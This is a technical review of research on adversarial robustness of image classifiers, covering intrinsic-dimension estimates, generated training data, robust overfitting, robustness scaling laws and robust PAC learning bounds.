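### The universal estimator of 2026

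Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, return to the two nearest neighbours and take the logarithm twice. Since ln(r₂/r₁) behaves like a standard random quantity divided by k, the average of −ln ln(r₂/r₁) approaches

ln k + 0.577

They prove that, as the number of points grows without limit, this holds for any smooth sheet and any density that is bounded above and stays above zero. The second logarithm keeps very small and very large ratios from dominating the average. On 24 artificial shapes with 2,500 points each, the average error was 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for the older two-neighbour method and 16.0% for Levina and Bickel's method.

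The guarantee is weaker for real datasets than "universal" suggests. Levina and Bickel's estimator also converges to the true dimension for any such distribution, but its estimates are too low in practice. Ong and colleagues adjust their formula for finite samples using simulated Gaussian data of known dimension, mostly between 10 and 40 dimensions for the image datasets. Levina and Bickel considered such calibration in 2004 but rejected it because the size of the error depends on the data's distribution. If photographs distort the distances differently from Gaussian data, the adjusted estimate will also be wrong.

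On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the new estimates were consistently higher than those of older two-neighbour methods. For single MNIST digits, all the nearest-neighbour methods compared, including the new one, gave estimates between 13 and 31, still far below the 66 to 152 from diffusion models.

Ong and colleagues also used autoencoders as a check, but got the opposite result from Stanczuk and colleagues. When the autoencoders rebuilt digits from as many numbers as the older method suggested, the error was about 20% higher than with the new estimate, and using more numbers than the new estimate didn't reduce it further. But they tried only 13 to 31 numbers, with small networks trained on one digit at a time. The point at which an autoencoder stops improving evidently depends on the autoencoder, so neither check establishes the dimension of MNIST.

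### What the uncertainty does to the covering count

Given the estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, any value of k from 20 to 45 is plausible for photographs. The table shows how many balls it takes to cover a flat cube of side 1 when k is 20 and when k is 45.

| Count | k = 20 | k = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest balls of radius 0.5 that volume allows | 4 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Balls of radius 0.5 in a regular grid | 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^37 |
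| Fewest balls of radius 1 that volume allows | 39 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

With balls of radius 1, the volume limit at k = 20 does not settle whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough. At k = 45, the same limit is 700,000 times the size of the training set. No existing method can reliably distinguish an intrinsic dimension of 20 from one of 45 for photographs, so a covering count cannot be used to determine how many images a robust classifier needs.

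A higher intrinsic dimension k can also weaken the argument, because the larger k is, the harder it is to maintain that learning works by covering. If MNIST has 130 dimensions, covering it at ten balls per axis takes 10^130 balls. Yet researchers have trained a network on 60,000 MNIST digits and proved that its robust accuracy is above 93%. Either the images vary too little along most of those dimensions to matter at the scale of the attack, or networks do not need anything close to a cover.

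### Entangled classes and sharp labels

The dimension of the data does not describe the shape of the boundary between classes. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, define entanglement as the number of connected flat pieces needed to separate two classes. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 rank in the same order by entanglement as by Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates, so either property could explain why they need different amounts of data.

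To separate the two, Kienitz and colleagues trained networks on pairs of interleaved spirals. They varied how tightly the spirals were wound and raised the intrinsic dimension by adding up to ten dimensions of random values unrelated to the class. For loosely wound spirals, these added dimensions had no clear effect on the number of training examples needed. For the most tightly wound spirals, each one raised that number by about 33. Raising only the ambient dimension made no difference.

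In their simplest fit, going from the loosest to the tightest spirals added about 170 examples, and going from 1 to 11 dimensions added about 100. Entanglement therefore mattered more than dimension, though this comparison depends on the ranges they tested. Their straight-line fits also covered only eleven dimensions, so they cannot distinguish linear growth from the early part of exponential growth.

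They found a similar pattern in photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. To reduce entanglement, they removed the 90% of images that seemed closest to the class boundary and filled the gaps with noisy copies of the rest. Adding up to 150 dimensions of noise then had no significant effect on the data needed. With the original images, 150 extra dimensions raised the share of the training set needed by 4 or 5 percentage points, while entanglement accounted for about 8 points. This fits the earlier example of two parallel 20-dimensional cubes, which a flat boundary learned from very few examples can separate despite their high dimension.

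Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied how abruptly labels change from one image to another. Their label sharpness, K, is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels. K was about 2.5 times higher for medical scans than for ordinary pictures. A small tumour can change a scan's correct label while leaving most of the image unchanged, whereas photographs from different classes usually look quite different.

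K enters the theory together with k. A new image is typically at a distance proportional to n^(−1/k) from the closest of n training images, and the faster labels can change over that distance, the larger the possible error. Konz and Mazurowski combine the two in an approximate upper bound on the test loss:

test loss ≲ constant · K · n^(−1/k)

If K increases 2.5-fold when k is 20, keeping this bound the same takes 2.5^20, or about 90 million, times as many images. Real networks may need far fewer, since this is only an upper bound. The covering argument has the same sensitivity, because halving the separation between classes at least halves the allowed δ, which multiplies the number of balls by at least about 2^k.

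Konz and Mazurowski trained six network designs on seven medical and four ordinary image collections, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. At similar estimated dimensions and equal numbers of images, the networks trained on medical images had much higher test losses and were easier to attack. Across a range of attacks, robustness fell as label sharpness rose. The study used ordinary training, so it doesn't measure how much data adversarial training needs. Medical images also differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides label sharpness, and eleven collections are too few to rule those out as the cause.

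## What happened when adversarial training was given more data, 2019 to 2026

Giving adversarial training more data is the simplest way to test whether it lacks data. Since 2019, researchers have added first real photographs and then artificial ones to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44%, for Mądry and colleagues' network, to about 75%, although larger networks and longer training account for part of the rise. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

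### Photographs without labels

Photographs are easy to collect, but labelling them takes human work. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training can use more photographs without more human labelling. An ordinarily trained network already labels most photographs correctly, and a trainer can penalise changes in the network's prediction within the ε-ball without knowing the correct label.

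They proved a version of this for the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can guess labels for the unlabelled ones. The learner multiplies each unlabelled example by its guessed label and averages the results. Suppose 70% of the guesses are right. Each right guess contributes the class centre θ and each wrong one contributes −θ, so the average contains 0.7θ − 0.3θ = 0.4θ. The noise mostly averages out as examples are added. Using 0.4θ instead of θ as the classifier's weights doesn't change its predictions, because they depend only on the sign of the weighted sum. The learner needs only a constant factor more examples than it would with true labels.

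Irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only half of the unlabelled images belong to one of the two classes, the learner needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many images in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training, the method that Raghunathan and colleagues later applied to the loss of clean accuracy. They took unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and used a classifier to pick the 50,000 most suitable for each class. With TRADES as the robust training step, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, a version of PGD tuned against their own network.

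The house-number dataset SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled pictures, so the effect of adding pictures could be measured with and without their labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra pictures, 86.0% with the pictures but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labelled photographs and the 500,000 unlabelled ones did better than robust training on all 50,000 labelled photographs alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the same idea independently and, according to Carmon and colleagues, reached comparable accuracy with pictures from the same collection.

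Returns diminished quickly. The first 100,000 unlabelled pictures gave about half of the gain from 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that the training settings also affected this comparison. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 percentage points. It suggested that the gains could not continue because fewer pictures further down the ranking show any of the ten classes. The owners of the collection that supplied the pictures later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

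### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to hold steady or improve. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks partway through and then falls, while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps decreasing. They called this robust overfitting.

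| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy during training (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

These accuracies were measured under PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked just after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother accuracy curves, with a lower peak and the same decline afterward.

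The finding changed how researchers read earlier progress. Stopping plain PGD training at its peak gave 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a clear improvement in method. The TRADES figure also came from a network saved before the end of training. (Rice and colleagues chose the best moment by looking at test accuracy, which flatters all of these peaks a little.)

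They tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalizing large weights, cutting patches out of the training pictures, and blending pairs of pictures. None did better than stopping training early, except adding unlabelled photographs. This gave a better network at some points in training, although accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

### Pictures from a generator

No large supply of suitable photographs was left, so Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) generated new pictures in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, sampled a million new pictures from it, and labelled these with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000. They then ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated pictures.

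The table compares five generators, using the same network design each time. FID is a standard measure of how much the generated pictures differ, as a group, from the real ones, and a perfect match scores 0. The middle column gives the share of generated pictures whose closest match is another generated picture, when each is compared with equal numbers of training, test and generated pictures. An ideal generator would score about a third.

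| Generator | FID | Closest match is generated (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4 |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 99.7 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7 | 58.2 |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.2 | 41.5 | 60.7 |

Even the Gaussian samples, which are coloured blurs, raised robust accuracy by about one point. Gowal and colleagues explain this with a theorem about networks of unlimited size. Such a network can become as robust as possible by training on pictures from an unrealistic generator if three conditions hold: the classifier that supplies the labels is right on every realistic picture, the generator has some chance of producing pictures near any realistic one, and it never produces one that fools that classifier. Real networks have limited capacity, and fitting blurs uses up some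 of it, so realism matters in practice. The labels can be fairly poor. Training with labels from a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate still gave a robust accuracy of 58.2%.

Robust accuracy reached 66.10% with a larger network and 100 million images generated by a diffusion model. The best earlier results for that network design were 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with extra photographs.

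Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model, and also measured how robust accuracy depends on the number of generated pictures. The figures below show robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a medium-sized network trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 pictures each, whether real or generated.

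| Generated pictures | At the best epoch (%) | At the last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points when training uses no generated pictures, and disappears when it uses 500,000. This is good evidence that the small training set causes it. A network trained on the same 50,000 photographs 400 times can memorise how to resist attacks on each one, which is much harder when most pictures appear only a few times.

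The levelling-off after a million pictures is less informative than it looks, because in 400 epochs the network processes only 20 million pictures. At least a fifth of those are originals, so it trains on at most 16 million generated ones, however many are available. With 20 million generated pictures, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated pictures, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. Wang and colleagues' largest network reached 70.69% with 50 million generated pictures and 2,000 epochs.

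### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight networks, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures. They repeated this with generators of different quality and fitted a formula to the test loss under attack. For a network with p parameters, trained on n pictures from a perfect generator, the fit is

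loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / p^0.24 + 9.89 / n^0.23

The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grows. The 0.48 is a floor that remains however large both become. Imperfect pictures raise the floor, which is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16, and lower the data term, which is multiplied by (1 + FID)^−0.28. The formula also predicted the results for two generators left out of the fit. To turn loss into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

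robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Their best generator had an FID of 1.65, which gives a floor of 0.56 and a data term of 7.53 / n^0.23. For a network with 366 million parameters, the two formulas then predict these accuracies:

| Generated pictures | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 63 |
| 100 million | 71 |
| 500 million | 74 |
| 10 billion | 76 |
| Unlimited | 79 |
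| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | 84 |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of that size on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct, with some originals mixed in. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the top result in the RobustBench table described earlier. The law also suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same computing budget as Wang and colleagues' best network, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%.

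With a perfect generator the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90%. Coming close to that floor would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

The 90% depends on a long extrapolation. The lowest losses in the experiments were around 0.7, and both the curve and the straight line have to hold well below that. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. The "perfect generator" is also judged by FID, which measures the match with the training pictures, so a generator that only copied those pictures would score close to 0 and add nothing. Gowal and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem with StyleGAN2, which had a better FID than DDPM but slightly memorised the training set. Its pictures helped less than DDPM's.

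### Attacked pictures that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and were right about 64% of the time on average. They did not label the other 7,371 pictures, but if they had labelled all of those correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

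Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if two of the four labellers gave its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. One photograph of a horse, for example, came to look like a dog. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

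This is a problem for the usual assumption that every picture in the ε-ball has the same correct label as the original. At 8 levels out of 255, the assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test pictures, at least when the attack targets a network that is already robust. The wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured does not prevent this, because they measured distances between real photographs, and an attacked picture of a horse can look like a dog without being close to any real photograph of a dog.

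The agreement between the two figures of 90% is weaker evidence of a true limit. The people saw pictures chosen to fool a network, so the study does not measure how they would do against attacks aimed at them. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 pictures before any attack, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors. People's answers also do not set a mathematical ceiling on accuracy measured with the original labels. For example, the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues would still classify the picture that looks like a dog as a horse. The count of 727 is only approximate because it comes from three labellers on a single team.

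### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues passed 74% with vision transformers, which had done poorly on CIFAR-10 when trained on the original photographs alone. They used the 50 million generated pictures that Wang and colleagues had released. Their larger network reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Much of the final gain therefore came from training longer on the same pictures.

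Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also used the diffusion model's internal signals. They added a term to the training loss that is lower when the classifier's internal signals on an attacked picture better predict the diffusion model's signals on the original. This raised the robust accuracy of a smaller vision transformer from 71.31% to 72.03%.

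| Source | Added pictures | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7 | 62.5 (PGD) |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
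| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 million generated | ViT-B/2 | 95.13 | 72.03 |

The MeanSparse network described earlier is slightly higher still, at 75.28%. Robust accuracy rose by about 4.6 points from 2021 to 2023 and by about the same amount from 2023 to 2025, but the later gain used far more computing.

On ImageNet, generated images at first helped much less. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million and gained 0.9 points at ε = 4/255, reaching 45.3%. Huang and colleagues, with a better generator and networks already trained on other photographs, gained 3 to 5 points from 4 million. Their best result, with the extra loss term, was 56.42%. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack after scaling up both the generated data and the network. Their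 abstract gives neither the perturbation size nor the network, so we can't tell how the figure compares with results at 4/255, such as the Swin-L network's 62.3%.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on a much wider range of data, from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. It finds that ten times as much data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while ten times as many parameters lower it by about 13.4%. These "attacks" were random changes, two kinds of masks, altered objects, corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. None of them searches the ε-ball for the worst picture, and a network can do well on all six and still have a robust accuracy near zero. The paper therefore measures robustness in a broader and weaker sense, and its results are of little use for estimating how much data adversarial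 training needs.

### Do generated pictures add information?

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 produces pictures from that dataset's 50,000 photographs, its designers' choices and random numbers. Strictly speaking, its pictures therefore add no information about the world beyond what the photographs contain.

The generated pictures do spread the existing information into places that the photographs missed. Murase and Nayar similarly filled in the views between their turntable photographs by smooth interpolation. The closest-match test of Gowal and colleagues supports this reading. About 29% of the diffusion pictures were closest to a training picture and 29% to a test picture, so the generator was not just copying what it had seen. When they made new pictures by blending pairs of training pictures, 90% were closest to a training picture and only 4% to a test picture. Rice and colleagues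 had found that this kind of blending does not improve on early stopping.

A network can even learn to resist attacks without the original photographs. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers on different mixtures of original and generated pictures and tested them with a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with only originals, 73.6% with only generated pictures, and 73.8% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with generated pictures alone.

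A poor generator leaves out much of the variety in the photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained one network only on BigGAN pictures. Its robust accuracy was 43% on real test pictures and about 95% on new BigGAN pictures, which were evidently much too easy. For a network trained only on the diffusion model's pictures, the gap was only 6 points.

Why good generated pictures help is still unclear. Wang and colleagues credit their quality, and found that robust accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4% as FID fell from 35.5 to 1.8. Nearly all of that gain had come by the time FID reached 2.5. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor, and point to evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. Their method raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without generated pictures, using only the diffusion model's internal signals. In a separate test with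 a million generated pictures, they replaced those signals with ones from a network trained to classify noisy pictures. Robust accuracy then fell slightly below its level without any such signals, so exposure to noise is not enough, and learning to generate pictures seems to matter.

These results support the claim that adversarial training wastes data. With the same network design and the same 50,000 photographs, robust accuracy was 57.14% without a generator and 70.69% with one. As far as AutoAttack can measure, the photographs must have contained enough information to reach at least the higher figure, and direct adversarial training did not extract it. A valid lower bound on the number of photographs needed for that accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50,000. Part of the gain comes from the generator's design, which builds in assumptions about pictures that the photographs alone do not supply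 and that a covering count does not include.

It is unknown how many real photographs would help as much as the generated pictures do. The 100 million generated pictures used in 2021 helped about as much as the extra photographs from Tiny Images, but the generators have improved since then, and none of these experiments used tens of millions of new photographs of the ten classes.

### Observed and predicted rates

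If each training image helps a learner only with similar images, error should fall roughly as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images and k is their intrinsic dimension. This is the rate in Konz and Mazurowski's bound. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^k times as much data. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, halving the data term takes about 20 times as much data (2^(1/0.23)). The table uses the range of k that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10.

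| Rate | Increase in data that halves the error | Fall in error from 20 times the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/13) | 8,192 times | 21 |
| n^(−1/20) | 1 million times | 14 |
| n^(−1/26) | 67 million times | 11 |
| Fitted data term, n^(−0.23) | 20 times | 50 |

The exponent of 0.23 is much less certain than the formula implies, because it depends on the floor. Taken at face value, it gives a k of 4.3, which is below even the lowest estimate for photographs and would mean that networks learn far faster than the covering argument allows.

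For the best generator and a network of fixed size, the fitted loss falls by 0.108 between 5 and 100 million images. The fitted curve has k = 4.3 and a plateau. A curve with k = 20 and no limit on robustness, which falls as n^(−1/20) towards a floor of almost exactly zero, has the same values at both ends of that range. Between the ends, the two curves never differ by much more than 0.007, or about half a percentage point of robust accuracy, so the two are hard to tell apart with experiments over this 20-fold range of data.

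The estimate also depends on what is measured. In the table from Wang and colleagues, robust error falls from 45.6% to 36.7% as the training set grows from 50,000 original pictures to 1.05 million in total. With no floor subtracted, this drop gives an exponent of 0.07 and a k of about 14. That k is within Pope and colleagues' range but does not confirm it, because the error in the same table levels off soon afterwards for reasons related to the length of training.

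The fitted law's exponent of 0.23 mixes the benefit of more pictures with the benefit of longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed each generated picture to the network about once, so a network with 20 times the data also trained for 20 times as long. The groups of Wang and Wu both found that longer training on a fixed set of generated pictures raises robust accuracy by several points. The law's n also counts pictures from a generator trained on only 50,000 photographs, not the independent samples from the world that the theory assumes.

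We could not infer k from even a clean exponent without knowing how the learner generalizes. If the learner exploits smoothness, its error can fall faster than n^(−1/k). For example, if the error fell as n^(−4/k), an exponent of 0.23 would correspond to a k of about 17.

The fitted law is still a usable guide to how much data and computing robust accuracy requires over the range that Bartoldson and colleagues tested. In that range, each further point of robust accuracy takes a large multiple of the previous data and computing. A test of the exponential claim would have to vary both k and the number of real photographs, hold the length of training fixed, and fit the same curve to ordinary training for comparison.

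## What general learning theory says about the extra data, 2019 to 2026

General learning theory aims for guarantees that hold for every data source, whereas scaling experiments measure one method on one collection of photographs, and the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues is a single artificial source. Theorists start from a class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design, and ask how many examples a learner needs to do almost as well under attack as the best classifier in the class, for any data and any set of allowed changes. They call this robust PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner's error under attack must come within a target α of the best classifier's ("approximately") with high probability over the draw of the training set ("probably").

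### The answer without an attacker

Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1. The guarantees depend on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, consider classifiers that assign +1 to points above a cut-off on a line and −1 to points below it. They can give a single point either label, but they can't give +1 to the lower of two points and −1 to the higher, so v is 1. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have v = d + 1, or 3,073 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

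Without an attacker and at a fixed confidence, a learner needs on the order of v/α examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and v/α² if none does. These numbers are the best possible for a learner that must handle every data source. Choosing any classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to them.

### Classifiers with hidden flaws

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked the same question with an attacker. Their formal counterpart of adversarial training is robust empirical risk minimization (robust minimization for short), which picks from the class a classifier that fails under attack on as few training examples as possible.

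They proved that robust minimization can fail even when v is 1. The construction works for any number of training examples. With 1,000 of them, it goes as follows:

1. Take 3,000 images whose ε-balls do not overlap. Choose 1,000 of them and place a secret point in the ball around each. Define a classifier that answers −1 at these secret points and +1 everywhere else.
2. Do the same for every other choice of 1,000 images, with new secret points each time. All these classifiers together form the class.
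3. Pick one classifier at random as the target. The data source produces only the 2,000 images that have none of the target's secret points nearby, and their correct label is +1. The target is therefore perfectly robust on this data.
4. The learner sees 1,000 examples and can find a classifier with no flaws near any of them. But that classifier has 1,000 flaws near other images, and the learner can't tell which of those images the source produces. On average, at least 500 of the flaws are near images that it does produce, so the robust error is at least 25%.

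The VC dimension is only 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two secret points of the same classifier always get the same label, and secret points of different classifiers never both get −1.

Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every training set size into a single class with v = 1. For this class, no amount of data is enough for any proper learner, meaning one that must output a classifier from the class.

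### Letting classifiers vote

An improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class, can avoid the hidden flaws. In the example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers always outputs +1, because each secret point is a flaw of only one classifier.

Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever the attack. Their learner runs robust minimization on many small subsets of the training set and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which gives more weight in each round to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. It then removes classifiers from the vote until a small part of the training set determines the final classifier. A classifier that depends on so few examples cannot have memorised the rest, so its success on the rest carries over to new data.

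Their bound on the number of examples is of order v·v*/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose answers can form every possible combination as the point varies. For linear classifiers v* is about as large as v, but for some classes it is 2^(v+1) − 1. A class with v = 10 could therefore have a v* of 2,047, which makes the bound about 20,000/α, compared with about 10/α without the factor v*. The bound is exponential in v in the worst case, but it is only an upper bound, so it left open whether another learner could need far fewer examples.

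### The same order as ordinary learning

In 2026 two independent papers removed the exponential factor. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that on the order of v/α examples are enough if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, and v/α² otherwise. These orders match those for ordinary learning, and they are the best possible because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker may change nothing. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved the v/α result slightly earlier by a related method, but its bound for classes without a perfectly robust classifier has extra logarithmic factors.

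Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. "Bagging" is an older name for training on random samples of the training set and letting the results vote. With n training examples, the method works as follows:

1. List every subset of the training set, from the empty set to the full set. There are 2ⁿ of them.
2. Run robust minimization on each subset, which gives 2ⁿ classifiers.
3. For a new image, find the share of these classifiers that answer +1.
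4. Answer +1 if the share is at least one half, and −1 otherwise.

This is the same as tossing a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, and averaging over all outcomes. The number of examples kept follows a binomial distribution, hence the name.

A vote among several classifiers is harder to attack than a single classifier because the attacker must find one change to the image that fools at least half of them at once, rather than exploit the flaws of just one.

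### Why the vote makes few errors

The proof counts leave-one-out errors. Train the vote on all but one of the n examples, attack the omitted example, and repeat this for every example. Let q be the number of omitted examples on which the attack succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60v, provided that some classifier in the class is robust on all n examples:

1. For each of the q failures, fix one attacked image that the vote gets wrong.
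2. Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit a given example, and the classifiers trained on these subsets are the ones that vote on it. At least half of them get its attacked image wrong, which makes at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers.
3. On average, a classifier therefore gets at least q/4 of the q attacked images wrong. None can get more than q wrong, so at least 1/16 of the classifiers must get q/5 or more wrong.
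4. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits how many patterns of right and wrong answers the class can produce on q images. For q of at least v, the limit is (2.718·q/v)^v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a share 1 / [16·(2.718·q/v)^v] of all subsets.
5. Each classifier is robust on the examples in its own subset. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all the examples that the pattern gets wrong. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets omit q/5 particular examples.
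6. Steps 4 and 5 together require

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (2.718·q/v)^v

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side grows only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60v. For example, when v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

The limit of 60v does not depend on the size of the training set. A new image is in the same position as an omitted one, so a vote trained on n − 1 examples has an average robust error of at most 60v/n. Reaching an average error of 1% therefore takes at most 6,000v examples. To get a guarantee that holds with high confidence, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the procedure on longer and longer initial stretches of the training data and let the resulting classifiers vote.

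The proof uses the attacker only to choose one attacked image per failure. It does not use the size or shape of the ball, the ambient dimension or the intrinsic dimension k. These can matter only by affecting v or whether the class contains a robust classifier.

If no classifier in the class is perfect, step 5 no longer works, because a classifier may fail on its own training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri then use part of the training data to learn what share of the votes +1 should need, instead of fixing it at one half.

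### Formal adversarial training on digital images

The class that a proper learner cannot learn from any amount of data requires infinitely many points in each ball. A digital image can be changed in only finitely many allowed ways, so a single run of robust minimization works. Montasser cites a bound on the number of training examples needed, which is of order v/α times the logarithm of the number of images in the ball, again ignoring smaller factors. The natural logarithm is about 8,700 for the ball around a CIFAR-10 image at 8 levels out of 255, but bagging removes this factor from the bound.

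Montasser and colleagues had already shown that proper learners sometimes need a factor of this kind. The formal version of adversarial training may therefore need, in the worst case, thousands of times as many examples as a vote over the same kind of classifier. This supports the claim that adversarial training wastes data. However, the worst case is a class built around hidden flaws, and nobody has shown that neural networks behave like such a class.

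### The number of training runs

With 50,000 training images, exact binomial bagging would train one classifier for each subset of the images, which is 2^50,000 classifiers, or about 10^15,051. In practice, a random sample of the subsets is enough. The sample size has to grow roughly in proportion to v*, so for linear classifiers it is about the same order as v.

For some classes, however, the exponential factor moves from the number of examples to the number of training runs. Montasser constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 and proves that fewer than v* runs of robust minimization can leave a learner with a robust error above 20%, however many examples it has. For v = 10, guaranteeing an error of 20% or less therefore takes at least 2,047 runs. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the best possible order. The lower bound applies to learners that can access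 the class only through robust minimization.

All of these results also assume that robust minimization finds the best robust classifier for each subset, which PGD training only approximates for neural networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of networks, each adversarially trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting.

### Why the earlier gaps remain

The new theorem is consistent with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. They fixed a data source on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. The theorem compares the hardest source for ordinary learning with the hardest source for robust learning. Ordinary and robust learning can be equally hard in these worst cases even if robust learning is much harder on a particular source.

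The table compares the theorem with three earlier results. It shows how the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target error grows with d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses a class just rich enough to contain the robust classifiers for that kind of data.

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning | General bound for robust learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes (Schmidt and colleagues) | 1 | √d | d |
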